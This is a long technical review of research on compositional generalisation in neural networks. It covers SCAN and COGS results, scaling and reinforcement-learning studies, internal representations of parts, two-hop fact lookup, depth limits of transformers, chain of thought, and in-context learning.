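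The 2023 network's success depended on the type of combination. It got about 1% or fewer of the cases wrong on the SCAN and COGS tests that put a familiar word in a new place. It got every case wrong on SCAN's long commands and on COGS sentences with new, more complex structures. Practice with changing word meanings had taught it to use new words in familiar structures, but not to build larger structures.

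*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports an objection to meta-learning. Each new test language comes from the same source as the practice languages, so one can argue that the network still doesn't generalise outside its training data, and that it doesn't explain how people do. This is a fair objection to meta-learning as a theory of the human mind, but it matters less for practical use, because a system with enough varied practice may rarely meet a completely new kind of task.

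### How people do on the same test

Lake and Baroni's 2023 study gave 25 people 14 examples in an invented language of coloured circles and asked them to answer 10 new instructions. They got 80.7% exactly right. When the correct answer was longer than any in the examples, they got 72.5% right. Nye and colleagues' program had done better than the human average in an earlier version of the experiment.

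People's errors were mostly reasonable guesses about how a language works. One common error was to replace each word with one circle, so "dax fep" became red followed by another colour instead of three reds. Another was to keep the circles in the same order as the words when the rule reversed them. Many real languages work this way, so these guesses would often help someone learning a new one.

The 2023 network also made both kinds of error. Lake and Baroni had included such errors in its training answers to reproduce human behaviour, so the network's errors are weaker evidence of human-like learning than they seem.

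People clearly needed fewer examples in the experiment, although all of them already spoke a language with words like "twice" and "after". The experiment doesn't show how people acquire the ability to learn from so few examples, and it doesn't give a human score on full-size SCAN. In their original paper, Lake and Baroni only suspected that people would have no trouble with "jump".

### Does scale bring compositional generalisation?

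Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, gave the most direct argument that ordinary networks need no special structure to generalise to new combinations. They trained plain multilayer networks on families of artificial tasks. Each family has a set of modules, and each task combines a few of them. Each module is a table of weights, and adding a task's tables together produces a small network that defines the correct answers. The network being trained receives a task description and an input, and has to give the correct output.

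The number of combinations grows very quickly, from 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16 to about 906,000 ways to choose 6 out of 32. Redhardt and colleagues held out between 12.5% and 99.9% of the tasks. Performance on the held-out tasks improved as the families grew, and the number of training tasks needed for good performance rose more slowly than the total. Holding out 99% of a family of 906,000 tasks still leaves about 9,000 to learn from.

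Larger networks also did better, given enough data. With 16 modules and up to 3 per task, the predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs on new combinations. This was true whether the task description named the modules, put them in a sentence or only gave examples of the task.

The result depended on which combinations were in the training data. Two conditions were necessary.

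1. Every module must appear in training.
2. The modules must not fall into separate groups that never mix.

The second condition matters because without it, the training data may not contain enough information to work out a new combination. For example, if a network learns only that a + b = 5 and c + d = 9, it cannot work out a + c, however much it practises those two sums. SCAN's "jump" test breaks a similar condition, because "jump" never appears with any other word in training. Networks also did noticeably worse when some modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

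Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate such a family of tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising the tasks would take exponentially many. This counters the claim that networks can't represent combinations efficiently. They leave open whether gradient descent will find the efficient solution, but in their experiments it often does.

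These tasks are also easier than SCAN in three ways. The modules are added together, so their order doesn't matter and the learner never has to apply one operation to the result of another. The held-out tasks use no more modules than the training tasks, so they test new combinations but not longer ones. An approximate answer can still score well, whereas one wrong action makes a SCAN answer wrong.

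Later tests on other tasks were less encouraging. *COGITAO* (2025) tested the claim on visual reasoning puzzles, with 100,000 training examples and networks of 1, 5 and 25 million weights. The larger networks did no better on new combinations, which shows that a bigger network isn't enough by itself. Redhardt and colleagues could still be right, because they claim that size helps only when the training data cover the tasks well, and 25 million weights is still small. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) likewise attributes success in vision models to the variety of combinations in training, not simply to the amount of data.

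A simulated robot also generalised better when the family of possible commands was larger. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), the robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. It succeeded on 85.1% of the new commands when there were 180 possible commands, but on only 29% when there were 48. It trained on 60 commands in the first case and 16 in the second, so the difference could come from the number of examples as well as from the richer vocabulary.

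Early evidence was mixed on whether larger language models generalise better. In 2022, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models of increasing size on compositional language tasks. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) reports that their larger models did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. When the models used examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, larger ones did better, but smaller fine-tuned models were still more accurate. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones do much better on COGS and CFQ. In 2026, two fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights scored around 80% on both, but at most 18% on SCAN's long commands.

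### What a pretrained model may already have seen

These newer scores are harder to interpret because the models were pretrained on much of the web before fine-tuning. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* that a combination missing from the fine-tuning data may have appeared in the pretraining text. We therefore can't tell what share of the combinations were in a model's training data, whereas we can count them for the early SCAN networks.

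Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by showing the model every example and asking it to write a program for the rule. Each input is a string of four letters with two options for each letter, so there are only 16 possible inputs. The output is a four-by-four grid of dots and stars, and each letter controls four of its squares. A program that uses this structure needs a table with 40 entries, whereas one that lists all 16 examples needs 320. The score runs from 0 for listing everything to 100 for the shortest correct table.

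OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 when each letter controlled one row, but less than 1 when each letter controlled four random squares. In the second case, its programs still almost never gave a wrong answer, but they contained about 318 entries on average, so o3-mini had mostly copied out the examples. An ordinary test would have counted those outputs as correct.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on random squares, 10. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results can't be used to judge current systems. But they show that a model can answer correctly without finding the rule, and that these models found the rule much more easily when it matched a familiar layout.

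### Does reinforcement learning help?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given answer piece by piece. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared the two on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the 8- and 7-billion-weight models that produced the scores of around 80%. Each model was first fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 for anything else.

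| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, long commands | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped a little every time. The training data covered 81% of SCAN's commands in the first test and 94% in the second. Both language models did worse on "turn left" than a far smaller recurrent network from Lake and Baroni, which scored 90.3% in 2017, although that network was the best of 180 designs.

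Fu and Liu also gave Llama ten attempts at each question and counted a success if any attempt was right. On SCAN's long commands, the fine-tuned model scored 23.8% and the best reinforcement-learning version 24.4%. On the hardest CFQ split, the scores were 83.3% and 83.6%. So reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to choose an answer it could already produce. Even with ten attempts, Llama's score on the long commands was not far above 20%, the share of those commands that contain none of the eight missing phrases.

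The training method partly explains this limit. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer is right, the average is 0.125, so training makes the right answer more likely and the other seven less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. When the model gets a combination right only once in a thousand attempts, all eight answers are wrong in over 99% of groups.

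Yuan and colleagues reported a more positive result in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They first taught a language model a set of invented functions that alter strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle new pairs of functions and improved on longer chains that it had not been trained on. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not have this effect.

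*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with this. It used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought large gains if the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those shorter chains, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the problems separately. Yuan and colleagues started with a general-purpose language model that had probably been trained on many multi-step problems, so it may have produced enough correct chains for reinforcement learning to reward.

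Studies with mathematics problems also suggest that training on separate skills isn't enough for models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two skills separately often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed when a problem needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69% on these chains, compared with 40% after the same kind of training on single problems. A model with 30 billion weights scored 78%, compared with 58%.

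*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combinations of skills also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not carry over to combinations. Thomm and colleagues saw the same imbalance with the pointer task, where training on the whole task made its parts much easier to learn.

A problem's difficulty can depend on its structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could solve games with more numbers than in training and could use arrangements they hadn't practised. But they learned balanced expressions such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3) before deeply nested ones, and they kept struggling with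 expressions nested on the right, such as 8 − (2 × (7 − 3)). This form may be harder because a model that writes from left to right has to write the 8 before it has worked out the rest.

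## Why can a network learn the parts and still fail to combine them?

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found that trained networks build their internal vectors out of separable parts. This is evidence against one explanation for the failures in the previous section, which is that the networks never represented the parts separately. A network that stored "jump left" as a single unit, for example, would have nothing to recombine. The finding led them to ask why networks that do represent the parts separately still generalise so poorly to new combinations.

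### Parts inside a network's vectors

The study addresses Fodor and McLaughlin's objection by testing whether ordinary networks learn Smolensky's tensor product scheme by themselves. The scheme pairs a vector for each element of a structure with a vector for its role, or position. Smolensky is a co-author of the study.

1. The researchers train an ordinary network on a task, such as reversing a list of up to six letters. One half of the network turns the list into a vector, and the other half turns that vector into the answer.
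2. They choose a set of roles, such as each letter's distance from both ends of the list.
3. They fit one vector for each letter, one for each role and a linear transformation, so that the tensor-product formula comes as close as possible to the network's own vector.
4. They feed the formula's vector to the second half of the network and check whether the answer is still right.

Ten recurrent networks that reversed lists still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time. Across four network designs and three list tasks, average accuracy was at least 97.3%. As expected, a formula that recorded which letters were present but not their order did badly.

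McCoy and colleagues then tested GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI with 20 billion weights, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for each problem with vectors from a fitted formula. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

The editing experiments are more persuasive because they show that the model uses these parts. The formula is a sum, so one can subtract the vector for "clever, describing the object" and add the vector for "clever, describing the subject". After this edit to "the spy helped the clever poet", GPT-OSS should answer as if the input had been "the clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

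In another test, the researchers fitted the formula without any list that had C in third place. For most networks, the formula still predicted the vectors for those lists far better than chance, which would be possible only if the network encoded "C" and "third place" separately. GPT-OSS on arithmetic was an exception.

However, the researchers withheld those lists only from the formula. The networks had been trained on lists with C in third place. McCoy and colleagues therefore suggest that a network may develop orderly vectors only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word. Its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, so if "queen" had never occurred in training, its vector would still hold its random starting values and the sum would not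 land near it. Marcus's network had the same problem with its last digit, whose weights never got a signal to change.

A lookup table is an extreme case, since most networks compute the vector for a new combination with weights they also use for old ones. McCoy and colleagues leave open how far the explanation applies to these networks. Their evidence comes from tasks that the networks already did well, so it can't show what the vectors look like when a network fails.

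The parts are also noisy. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's vector for the final full stop. It reconstructed 71% exactly from the real vectors, but 96% from the formula's cleaned-up versions, which it had never seen in training. Noise that does little harm in a short sentence could matter more in a long combination, although nobody has tested that here.

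### Adjectives and nouns

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used three tests to compare models' answers with the contents of their internal vectors.

- A runner who set a new record set a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief need not be the arrest of a thief.
- A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

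Dhar and colleagues put the questions to twelve models from four families, then trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the models' vectors. The classifiers consistently beat chance, but the models' own answers were erratic, and larger models often did worse. On the coat test, for example, Gemma 2 scored 77% with 2 billion weights and 45% with 9 billion. They conclude that models encode compositional information reliably but often fail to use it.

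Part of the gap may arise because some of these models strongly favoured one answer, which is a different problem from failing to combine an adjective with a noun. On the elephant test, five of the twelve models had a weighted F1 of exactly 33.33%, the score a model gets by giving the same answer to every question when the two answers are equally common. On the thief test, three models from different families all scored 78.49%, which would also fit a constant answer. Unlike a classifier trained on labelled examples, a prompted model hasn't been taught where to draw the line between yes and no.

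Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a classifier can find information that the model never uses. Their models date from 2023 and 2024. The best evidence from tracing the failure through a network comes from tasks that chain two facts.

### Looking up two facts in a row

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small language models on 20 chains, such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris. Each model correctly answered at least 39 of the 40 single-fact questions but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. A typical mistake was to stop at the middle of the chain, answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

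Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, reproduced the problem in an eight-layer transformer. They trained it from scratch on invented facts so that the researchers knew everything it had seen. The network trained on 40,000 individual facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. It also trained on two-fact chains, but these used only 95% of the facts.

The network first memorised the training data. It fitted that data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of the untrained chains right. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right, as long as they used facts that appeared in training chains. This is grokking, the same delayed improvement as in the addition experiment. On chains built from the 5% of facts that didn't appear in training chains, it did not improve, even after two million steps.

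To see why, suppose the trained network handles one of their examples, "Barack's wife was born in", in the same way as it handles the invented facts.

1. At the word "wife", layers 1 to 5 look up the first fact and produce a vector for Michelle.
2. At "born in", the same layers carry the second question upwards without answering it.
3. Layers 6 to 8 bring Michelle and "born in" together and look up 1964.

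Step 3 works only if layers 6 to 8 store the fact that Michelle was born in 1964. The lower layers can complete "Michelle was born in" on their own, so the network needs a second copy of the fact in the upper layers for step 3. Training creates that copy only if some training chain uses the fact as its second step. Otherwise, the network may correctly complete "Michelle was born in" but fail when the chain starts from Barack.

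The same account explains why the network stopped memorising the other chains. By the paper's figures, the training data contained about 274,000 chains. Memorising them along with the single facts would require storing about 314,000 items, while keeping two copies of each single fact requires only 80,000. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and that solution doesn't need an upper copy of a fact that never came second in a training chain.

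The network learned to compare facts, although it had failed to compose them. It could tell which of two people was younger from ages it had already learned, even for people who had never appeared in a training comparison. The lower layers look up both ages at once and the upper layers only compare them, so the network needs to store each fact only once. Transformers can therefore combine facts in new ways on at least some tasks.

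Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the two positions in the chain. In the table, a fact is "practised" if it belongs to the group used in the training chains.

| First fact | Second fact | New chains |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | succeeds |
| not practised | practised | succeeds, but later in training |
| practised | not practised | fails |
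| not practised | not practised | fails |

Only the second position matters, as the storage explanation predicts. Zhang and colleagues also found that, for single facts, the layers above the fifth do little more than convert a finished answer into an output word through a fixed linear map, so training on single facts doesn't teach those layers to look anything up.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. They first trained the upper layers on the missing single facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words, and performance on the failing chains improved substantially. They also built a looped network, in which the top four layers share weights with the bottom four. This sharing lets the second lookup use the same stored facts as the first, and the network generalised on all four kinds of chain. Wang and colleagues had reported an improvement from similar weight sharing.

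Some later work complicates this account. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a network can grok without using the two-step route, and can acquire the route without grokking. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the network also learns to map each middle item to itself. The network can then complete some new chains, but the researchers who proposed the remedy think it does so by learning a direct shortcut from start to answer instead of taking two steps.

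### Do large language models have the same problem?

Real text mentions a well-known fact in many ways, including as the second link of a chain, so a large model has more chances to store it where the upper layers can use it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports results that fit this idea. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on invented facts, failed to combine two of them without written steps but could combine one with a real fact. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* cites evidence that larger models are better at the first lookup but barely better at the second.

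Tests that require a model to combine two facts can overstate or understate its ability to do so. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "the United States" because her name often appears near that country's. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, uses this example and removes questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that one correct answer to a question about a single fact doesn't prove that a model knows the fact reliably, so a wrong answer to the combined question may be a failure of memory.

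The failure rate also varies. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models that answered both sub-questions correctly still failed the combined question in up to 18% of cases, far less often than the small models did with their 20 chains.

The newest measurements are much higher. *Think Fast* (2026) introduced a set of tests for models that must answer immediately. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported results for OpenAI's newest flagship model, including these scores.

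| Test, with no written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra made no errors on lookups of up to ten steps. The two models had different prompts, so the gaps are approximate, but the difference between 63% and 100% is too large for prompt wording alone to explain.

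Rohan Subramani tested Astra informally with questions he had made up, which makes memorised answers unlikely. One question asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra always answered correctly, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time. Subramani then added steps to the start of the question. Describing Belgrade as the last capital down the Danube lowered Astra's score to 70%. Also describing the Danube as the longest river through Ulm lowered it to 62%, and describing Ulm as Einstein's birthplace lowered it to 20%. Einstein's birthplace is not an obscure fact, so the last drop suggests that each extra step itself makes errors more likely.

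Fortune (2026) reported claims that Astra passes information through some of its layers more than once. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of the technique. Subramani guesses that this looping explains the improvement, because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. This explanation would match Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model. No published test distinguishes between the two explanations.

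Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that a larger model would also do more hidden computation before each word. But adding layers and repeating them might differ in how they affect the use of stored facts. A new layer with its own weights needs its own copy of a fact, whereas a repeated layer reuses the copy it already has. Wang and colleagues' larger networks trained faster than the small ones but failed on the same chains.

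These scores are evidence against the claim that a network with frozen weights can't combine what it knows. To answer each newly invented question, the model follows a chain of four or five facts without writing anything down. Chollet could reply that following a chain is a single familiar program applied to new facts, which is a weaker ability than building a new program.

### How much a fixed number of layers can do

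A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next one. If a task needs more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, no amount of training will help.

Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved a simple version of this limit in 2024. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the birthplace of each mother, and asks where one person's mother was born. The network is a single attention layer with H heads, and it uses vectors of d numbers stored at p bits each. If H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n, the layer can't answer all such questions correctly.

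A single layer can't identify the mother before it processes the birthplaces, so its heads have to pass on a summary of the whole birthplace table. Writing down an arbitrary table of n entries with n options each takes n log₂ n bits, which gives one side of the inequality. Each head passes on d numbers and one scaling factor, which gives the other side.

For a layer with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits of precision, the limit is about 148,000 bits. The theorem applies only to tables with about 11,000 entries or more. With 22,000 entries, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% on random tables and questions. The proof covers only one layer. In a two-layer network, the first layer can find the mother and the second can find her birthplace, so the theorem doesn't explain why an eight-layer network fails to combine two facts.

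William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a broader result in 2023. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only as the logarithm of the input length, a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute anything the transformer can. Each gate in such a circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are 1. The class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

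This may rule out solving a shell game with five cups, in which the model gets a list of swaps and must work out where each cup ends up. The problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If the two classes are different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no transformer of the kind described can track the cups correctly for lists of every length.

The length at which a particular network must fail could be very large, and the theorem does not specify it. Instead of following the swaps one by one, a network can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A list of 100 swaps takes 7 rounds and a list of a million takes 20. Liu and colleagues proved in 2023 that transformers can use this kind of shortcut, with a number of layers that grows as the logarithm of the length. Large models have dozens of layers, so depth alone is a poor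 explanation for their failures on short problems. The proof does not establish whether gradient descent finds the shortcut.

### Multiplication and the growth of errors

Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied multiplication, logic puzzles and the problem of choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum. They note that all these tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. The limit on depth therefore can't explain the failures they found.

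"Faith and Fate" (2023) is best known for finding that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and that accuracy fell to about zero as the numbers got longer. The paper also reports that GPT-3, after fine-tuning on well over a million multiplications, was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training included step-by-step working.

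"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) represented each problem as a graph of steps and found that GPT-3 tended to succeed when large pieces of the graph had occurred in its training data. Models also learned patterns that need only part of the procedure. For example, the last digit of 347 × 286 depends only on 7 × 6 = 42, so a model can get the final 2 without doing the rest of the multiplication.

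The theoretical part of the work is about how errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability q, errors are independent, and a wrong step almost never leads back to the right answer, then the chance of getting n steps right is about qⁿ.

| Accuracy of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

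Errors accumulate exponentially only if they go uncorrected. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate on each step does every step three times and takes the majority answer. If the three errors are independent, each step is then wrong about three times in 10,000, and the system gets through 100 steps correctly 97% of the time instead of 37%.

The multiplication scores in *Faith and Fate* don't support Chollet's reading of the paper, which is that these models don't compose at all and only match pieces they have seen. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the products of more than half of the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. Joining remembered pieces into a correct new answer is also composition, even if the pieces are larger than a mathematician would choose.

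But the scores don't fit a correct procedure with occasional mistakes either. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes roughly 20 small steps, so a score of 59% corresponds to about 97.4% accuracy on each step. Five-digit numbers take roughly 56 steps, and at the same accuracy GPT-4 should have got 23% of them right. Dziri and colleagues found that it got almost none right. It seems that GPT-4 could combine a few steps but had no general method to extend. The result is specific to models from 2023. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on the arithmetic questions in the *Think Fast* collection without written steps, though these may be easier than long multiplication.

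### What changes when a model writes its steps down

Chain of thought directly addresses the two-fact problem. Once the model has written "Michelle", that word becomes part of its input. The lower layers can then look up her year of birth, as they would for a single question, so the upper layers don't need a second copy of the fact.

Writing out intermediate steps also removes the limit on depth, because each written word goes through all the layers again. A network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words can carry out up to 100,000 layer computations in sequence. In the shell game, the network could write the position of the cups after each swap, so it would only have to work out one swap at a time.

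Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, whose vectors grow only as the logarithm of the input length, can use T written steps to compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. Roughly, it writes the result of one gate at a time and looks back at the earlier results that each gate needs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in the same year that transformers given a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Their proof assumes idealised attention and a small change to how the network normalises its vectors. They also showed that a logarithmic number of steps adds only a little power, so long problems need many written steps.

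Some of the benefit may come from something other than what the steps contain. In the Astra tests, adding the numbers 1 to 500 after each competition problem raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, although those numbers contain no intermediate results. They give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but no extra depth.

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. They also assume that the network carries out every step correctly. A model that makes mistakes is still more likely to go wrong as its answer gets longer, unless it checks its work.

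Writing out steps also helps a model only if it can pick the right facts to use at each step. Wang and colleagues made a harder version of their comparison task, in which the answer depends on finding two intermediate people, who each appear in more than 900 facts on average. There are three possible answers, so guessing would score 33.3%. With all the facts in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 28.7% when it answered directly and 11.3% when it wrote out its reasoning, mostly because it concluded that the question was undecidable. GPT-4 Turbo, given a relevant selection of the facts, scored 33.3% when it answered directly and 31.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. A small transformer that had trained on the facts until it grokked them scored 99.3%. The two commercial models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may search far better.

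## Does in-context learning build new procedures or retrieve old ones?

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet claims there is "overwhelming evidence" that in-context learning is retrieval, and that a prompt's examples only make the model fetch functions it memorised during training. The rival hypothesis is that the network uses the examples to construct, in one forward pass (one run of the input through the layers), a procedure that its weights did not already contain.

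If the prompt only selects a stored procedure, adding examples can't improve the answers beyond what the best stored procedure allows. Success should also depend on how familiar the task is. Chollet makes the stronger claim that success has nothing to do with the problem's complexity. If the network constructs new procedures, extra examples should keep helping on unfamiliar tasks, and a simple unfamiliar task should be easier than a complicated one.

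A stored procedure can itself be a method of learning. A spreadsheet's line-fitting procedure never changes, but it produces a new line for each set of points. A network that had stored something similar would be both retrieving a method and constructing a function. So it matters whether each experiment tested a new input, a new function or a new kind of function.

### Fitting new functions in a single pass

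The cleanest experiments train small networks on data the researchers made themselves. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, used linear functions, which multiply each input number by a secret weight and add up the results. With two input numbers, the examples (1, 0) → 3 and (1, 1) → 5 imply weights of 3 and 2, so (2, 1) should give 8. Garg and colleagues used inputs of 20 numbers and trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on 32 million prompts, each with its own random linear function.

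Least squares, the standard method for this problem, finds the function exactly after 20 examples. The transformer's average error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an average error of 1.

A store of memorised functions can't explain this. Garg and colleagues calculated that picking the best of the 32 million training functions would give an error of about 0.2. By a rough calculation, the store would need around 10³³ functions to bring that down to 0.0006. A network they trained on only 10,000 different functions reached a similar accuracy, although the best of those functions would give an error of about 0.5.

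The same method worked for small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. With 100 examples in the prompt, the transformer predicted the outputs of new trees more accurately than two standard tree-learning algorithms. But it had an advantage, because it had been trained on a huge number of trees of exactly this type, while the standard algorithms had no prior information about them.

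In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues wrote the two hypotheses as formulas and tested which one a network followed. They used linear functions of 8 numbers, with some noise in the outputs, and varied the number of functions in training.

- The retrieval formula takes a weighted average of the training functions. A function's share falls exponentially with its squared error on the prompt's examples.
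- The construction formula is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the weights slightly towards zero to allow for noise. It doesn't use the list of training functions at all.

Suppose training contained only y = x and y = 3x, and the prompt's examples come from y = 5x. At the study's noise level, the retrieval formula settles on y = 3x after the single example 1 → 5, and further examples don't change that. Ridge regression estimates a multiplier of 4 after that one example and 4.88 after ten copies of it.

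Networks trained on up to about 64 functions followed the retrieval formula, doing well on those functions and badly on new ones. As the number of functions grew, the networks moved towards ridge regression and learned to handle new functions. More training on the same functions pushed networks towards retrieval below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, and towards ridge regression above it.

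For any finite list of training functions, the retrieval formula gives the lowest possible training error, so the networks that could handle new functions had not fully minimised their training error. Weight decay, the penalty that removed memorised answers in the addition experiment, lowered the number of training functions needed for this. Larger networks needed more functions, presumably because they could memorise a longer list.

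These two studies refute the version of the retrieval hypothesis in which the network stores each function separately. The network could still be retrieving a stored method for fitting linear functions, because every new function was linear too.

### Adding a line to a wave

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested new kinds of function. They trained transformers of the same size on about a billion prompts drawn from two families of functions at a time. The networks were very good at identifying the family from the examples. For instance, a network trained on two families of linear functions, one using all 20 inputs and the other only two, did almost as well on each as a network trained on that family alone.

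The networks failed on some functions that combined two families. After training on straight lines and on waves, a network could fit either from a few examples. Yadlowsky and colleagues then gave it points from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave dominated, but when both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and didn't follow the points in the prompt.

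The networks also failed on waves with extreme frequencies, although they handled fairly rare ones. The training waves averaged one cycle per unit, and only about 100 of the billion prompts would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

Chollet's account predicts this pattern, since the network had learned both lines and waves but couldn't add them. But the training data included no sums of functions from different families, so even the best possible learner for that data would have treated a sum of a line and a wave as impossible. For the same reason, the design didn't meet Redhardt and colleagues' condition for generalising to new combinations. The experiment would be better evidence about language models if training had included some sums and left out others, because ordinary text contains many combined tasks.

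### Vectors that trigger a task

Researchers can also look for the retrieved procedure inside a language model. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a single vector can carry much of what a prompt's examples convey.

1. They gave a model prompts with ten examples of a task, such as words and their opposites, and recorded the average output of each attention head at the end of the prompt. Attention heads are the components that move information between words.
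2. They shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed any task. They then replaced one head's output with its recorded average and measured how much more likely the right answer became.
3. They added up the recorded averages of the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they used ten heads. The sum is the function vector for the task.
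4. They added this vector to a middle layer while the model processed a new word without any examples.

Across six tasks, the function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completes "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but it did so 68% of the time with the vector for opposites.

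The vector triggers a procedure that the later layers carry out, which is close to Chollet's picture of a prompt as an address. However, the six tasks included naming capitals, translating into French and forming the past tense, all of which a model learns from ordinary text. Retrieval is the obvious way to do a task the model has already learned, so the finding doesn't show what happens with a task that training never covered.

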